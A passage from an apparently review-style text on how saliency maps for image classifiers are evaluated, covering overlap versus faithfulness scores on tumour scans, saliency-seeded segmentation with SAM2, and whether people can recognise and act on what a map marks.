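| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Hit rate on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Inside share | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Overlap with the tumour clearly improved, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one declined and one tied. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report overlap and faithfulness separately and shouldn't treat an improvement in one as an improvement in the other.

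Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. We would expect this if the new network gave higher probabilities to damaged pictures regardless of what its maps marked. The two scores may therefore reflect a change in the network more than a change in the maps.

The experiment doesn't show that faithfulness stayed the same, because the insertion and deletion scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between rounds, enough to hide a small improvement. The study covers one dataset, one architecture, one saliency method and one random seed, and it has no numerical measure of the consistency the loss was meant to produce.

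The dataset is another reason not to trust overlap. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which information outside the tumour was enough to predict its type, partly because of how the slices had been selected. Both networks classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, but their maps had a hit rate below 13%. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may have used the surrounding anatomy, and we can't tell which from the overlap score.

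### Maps as substitutes for segmentations

In weakly supervised segmentation, researchers train a segmentation network from class labels alone, using saliency maps as initial masks. They need the maps to cover the whole object and aren't trying to explain the classifier. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 position paper by Somani and Prasad, argues that this use is fragile because the maps mark what decided the class, which may be only a bird's belly or an aeroplane's wings.

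For a ResNet-50 on VOC 2012, the average IoU between the saliency map and the object's mask was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for integrated gradients and 0.46 for LIME. Maps of the same picture also differed between methods, and the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME maps was often below 0.4.

Somani and Prasad then combined several maps and used their highest and lowest values as hints for SAM2, a general segmentation model. The resulting masks had an average IoU of 78.4%, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on full outlines. They attribute this success to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the hints. The masks are therefore poor explanations of the classifier even though they segment the object well, since most of their shape comes from SAM2, which is a separate model.

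They recommend judging a map by its use. If a map highlights only a bird's belly, that is a defect for someone who needs the whole bird highlighted, but not for an auditor who wants to know that the network used only the belly.

### Maps that people can name

Overlap with named regions is still worth measuring, because people can act on a map only if they can say what it marks. Zhou and colleagues describe a hospital whose cancer X-rays carry a timestamp in one corner. People can use a map to discover that the network relies on the timestamp only if someone recognises that the highlighted corner contains it. A map of thousands of scattered pixels might be equally faithful to the network, but nobody could use it to identify the problem.

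For this purpose, the outlines should cover more than the target object. If annotators also outline the water, the faithful map of the boat network has an inside share of 1 for "water", and the user can name the fault. Marking the parts of an object helps in the same way. The bird photographs that Kibria and Lafond used come with 15 marked points for parts such as the beak and tail, so a map that highlights only the beak can still be scored as recognisable.

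A recognisable map can also do more harm when it is wrong. Yang and Kim chose dogs for their tests partly because a false highlight on a dog is more likely to mislead people than one on a meaningless patch. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about SmoothGrad, whose maps are easier to read than plain gradients, although nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth. They treat agreement with human judgement as evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

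Overlap scores don't measure whether better-aligned maps help people, so that has to be tested separately. Yang and Kim present their scores as an inexpensive check to run before studies with people. Selvaraju and colleagues asked workers to name the object that a map depicted, which measures how recognisable the map is, but didn't ask them to predict what the network would do. To test prediction, researchers could show people several maps from the boat network and then ask how it would classify a boat on a trailer in a car park. Maps that marked the boats would lead people to answer "boat", while maps that marked the water would help them foresee the network's mistake.
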